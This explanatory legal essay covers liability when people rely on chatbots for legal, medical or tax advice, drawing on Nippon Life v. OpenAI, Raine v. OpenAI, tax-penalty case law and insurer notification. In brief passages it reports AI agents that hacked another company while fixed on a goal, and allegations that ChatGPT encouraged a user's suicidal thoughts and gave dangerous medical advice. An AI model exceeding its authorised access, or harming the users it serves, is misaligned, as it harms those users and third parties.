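Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of wanting it both ways by promoting ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers while describing it as a machine that predicts words. But both positions can be true, since a book of legal forms also helps people without lawyers and has no intentions.

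Nippon's better reply is that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. Nippon argues that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool under product liability law, and that OpenAI showed its intent through the way it trained the model. It also alleges that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors them. Nippon has pointed to OpenAI's report on AI agents that hacked another company, in which OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

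Nippon is using the product argument to try to hold OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT wrote. It has not made a separate product liability claim, and Illinois courts generally don't award damages under that law for purely financial losses such as legal fees. Nippon still has to prove that OpenAI induced the breach, and its own timeline doesn't help, because Dela Torre told Probst that she wanted to challenge the settlement before the conversations Nippon describes.

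Kalish points out that Illinois has a 1917 law banning corporations from providing legal services, which seems to fit OpenAI well, but Nippon based its licensing claim on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. The claim would be even harder to make in England, where anyone may give general legal advice and only certain work, such as conducting a court case for someone else, requires authorisation.

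The case was pending when Kalish wrote on October 9, 2026, and the judge does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's motion by early December. A ruling for Nippon would not show that Dela Torre could recover anything herself. Nothing in the complaint suggests that Probst is liable to her, since he answered within four days and the court agreed with him.

### Users who sue chatbot makers

Some users have brought their own claims. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor's suit in a California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked lung artery). To win a negligence claim, he would have to show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care and that he would have gone to a doctor in time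 if ChatGPT had answered properly.

Mandagere relates that duty to another Californian case, *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI should have had safeguards for vulnerable users. OpenAI says that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to contact crisis services. A ruling on what OpenAI owes its users would probably affect the pastor's claim too, although the Raine case isn't about professional advice.

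The taskforce thinks the makers of general-purpose models could owe a duty in England when harm is a foreseeable result of foreseeable use. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that they will not usually be liable for harm they couldn't foresee. Because OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it would struggle to argue that medical questions were unforeseeable. It could argue more plausibly that nobody could have predicted a particular error, or that the user ignored advice to see a doctor.

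Chatbot makers also rely on their terms of use. OpenAI told the court in the Nippon case that its users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon alleges that OpenAI did not ban tailored legal advice until October 29, 2025, months after Dela Torre began using ChatGPT. However, OpenAI's rules for developers had contained similar wording earlier.

Such terms help a maker but may not protect it completely. In 2025, a judge in Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken its false statement as fact. A court may also hold a user who ignores the same warnings partly responsible for their own loss. But the terms are an agreement with the user, so they don't bind an outsider such as Nippon. And in Britain, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability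 for death or injury that its negligence causes.

Product liability would make things easier for an injured user, who would have to prove a defect but not carelessness. Countries differ on whether it covers a chatbot:

- **Britain:** The law applies to goods, so it usually reaches AI only as part of a physical product, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains. The Law Commission is reviewing it.
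- **European Union:** A new directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not the cost of bad tax advice. Its preamble also says that information is not a product, so a court will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is software or information.
- **United States:** In a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of a chatbot app, as distinct from the ideas it expressed. Other courts may disagree.

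No court appears to have held a chatbot maker liable to a user for wrong legal, medical or tax advice. Until one does, a client who dismisses an adviser and follows a chatbot may have nobody to recover the loss from.

### Whether a chatbot excuses a tax penalty

Tax authorities can add a penalty to the tax a client should have paid. In the United States, the penalty is normally 20% of the underpayment if the taxpayer was negligent or substantially understated the tax, so a $10,000 underpayment costs another $2,000. The taxpayer can avoid the penalty, but not the tax, by showing reasonable cause and good faith.

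A taxpayer can avoid a tax penalty by relying on a human adviser. Under the Tax Court's test in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the taxpayer must show that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise, that the taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that the taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgement.

A chatbot almost certainly fails the first part. The regulations describe advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer", and OpenAI insists that ChatGPT is not a person. The second part would often be a problem too, because so many wrong answers result from facts the client left out.

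A taxpayer can still argue more generally that they made an honest effort to get the tax right. The regulations take account of their experience, knowledge and education, and allow for an honest and reasonable misunderstanding of the law. Someone with a simple return who asked a chatbot, followed its link to the tax authority's website and misread an ambiguous page has a fair argument, but someone who claimed $60,000 of losses because a chatbot said "yes" does not.

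Cases about tax software support the same conclusion. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court refused to excuse a taxpayer who blamed his software, observing that the software is only as good as the information its user enters. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), it excused a man who made a single data-entry mistake in an otherwise careful return. A chatbot can be wrong even when its user enters everything correctly, so these cases don't settle the question.

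A client who overrules their accountant is in the weakest position. They can't claim to have relied on advice they rejected, and the accountant's written warning is evidence that they knew of the problem. If the accountant's advice was wrong and the client followed it, the client may escape the penalty and can sue the accountant for other losses.

In Britain, the penalty for a careless mistake in a tax return can reach 30% of the tax lost. A taxpayer who took reasonable care owes no penalty, and the standard depends on their abilities and circumstances. Clients who gave a competent accountant the full facts and had no reason to doubt the answer have usually taken reasonable care. A court would probably expect someone who asked a chatbot about anything complicated to check the answer with the tax authority or an adviser.

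British tribunals have so far dealt mainly with taxpayers who used AI to argue their appeals. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a woman appealed against a penalty for failing to report a capital gain and cited nine decisions that did not exist. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known this, but upheld the penalty because she had no reasonable excuse for not reporting the gain. In *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (2025), an unrepresented taxpayer also cited invented decisions in his written argument. The Upper Tribunal did not consider him highly culpable, because he had no legal training.

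Neither taxpayer had blamed a chatbot for the original tax mistake. No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 in either country appears to have decided whether relying on one would excuse such a mistake.

### When to tell the insurer

An adviser should notify their professional indemnity insurer as soon as a client claims compensation or the adviser learns of something that could reasonably lead to a claim. Most of these policies cover claims that clients make, or problems that the adviser reports, during the policy year, usually regardless of when the mistake happened.

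Suppose an accountant's policy ends on March 31. On March 20, a client forwards a chatbot answer. The accountant checks it and realises they missed a £30,000 allowance. If they tell the insurer that week, the current policy should cover the claim even if the client doesn't make it until June. If they wait, the old insurer can argue that it wasn't told in time, and the new one that the accountant already knew. English solicitors' compulsory insurance is less strict, mainly to protect clients, but the insurer may try to recover what it paid from the firm.

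An adviser has no reason to notify anyone just because a client prefers a chatbot's opinion. An adviser who receives a letter alleging negligence and asking for money does have reason to, even if a chatbot plainly wrote the letter and half the cases in it are invented. The accusation that Dela Torre's former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank page would also be worth reporting, however confident they were of defending against it.

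Advisers should speak to their insurer before admitting liability or offering to pay, because many policies require the insurer's consent. This doesn't justify hiding the mistake, since English solicitors have to be honest with clients when things go wrong, and doctors have a similar duty. The accountant can call the insurer first and tell the client later that day that the allowance was available but missing from the return. An apology is not in itself an admission of negligence in England.

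Doctors may need to contact someone else. In England, state schemes cover negligence claims about NHS treatment, while a doctor in private practice would call a defence organisation or a commercial insurer.

AI may also affect what an insurance policy covers. Law360's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design Reliance* reports that architects' use of AI is changing how insurers judge risk. Before relying on a design that a client got from a chatbot, an architect should check the policy for an AI exclusion, and ask the insurer in writing if the wording is unclear.
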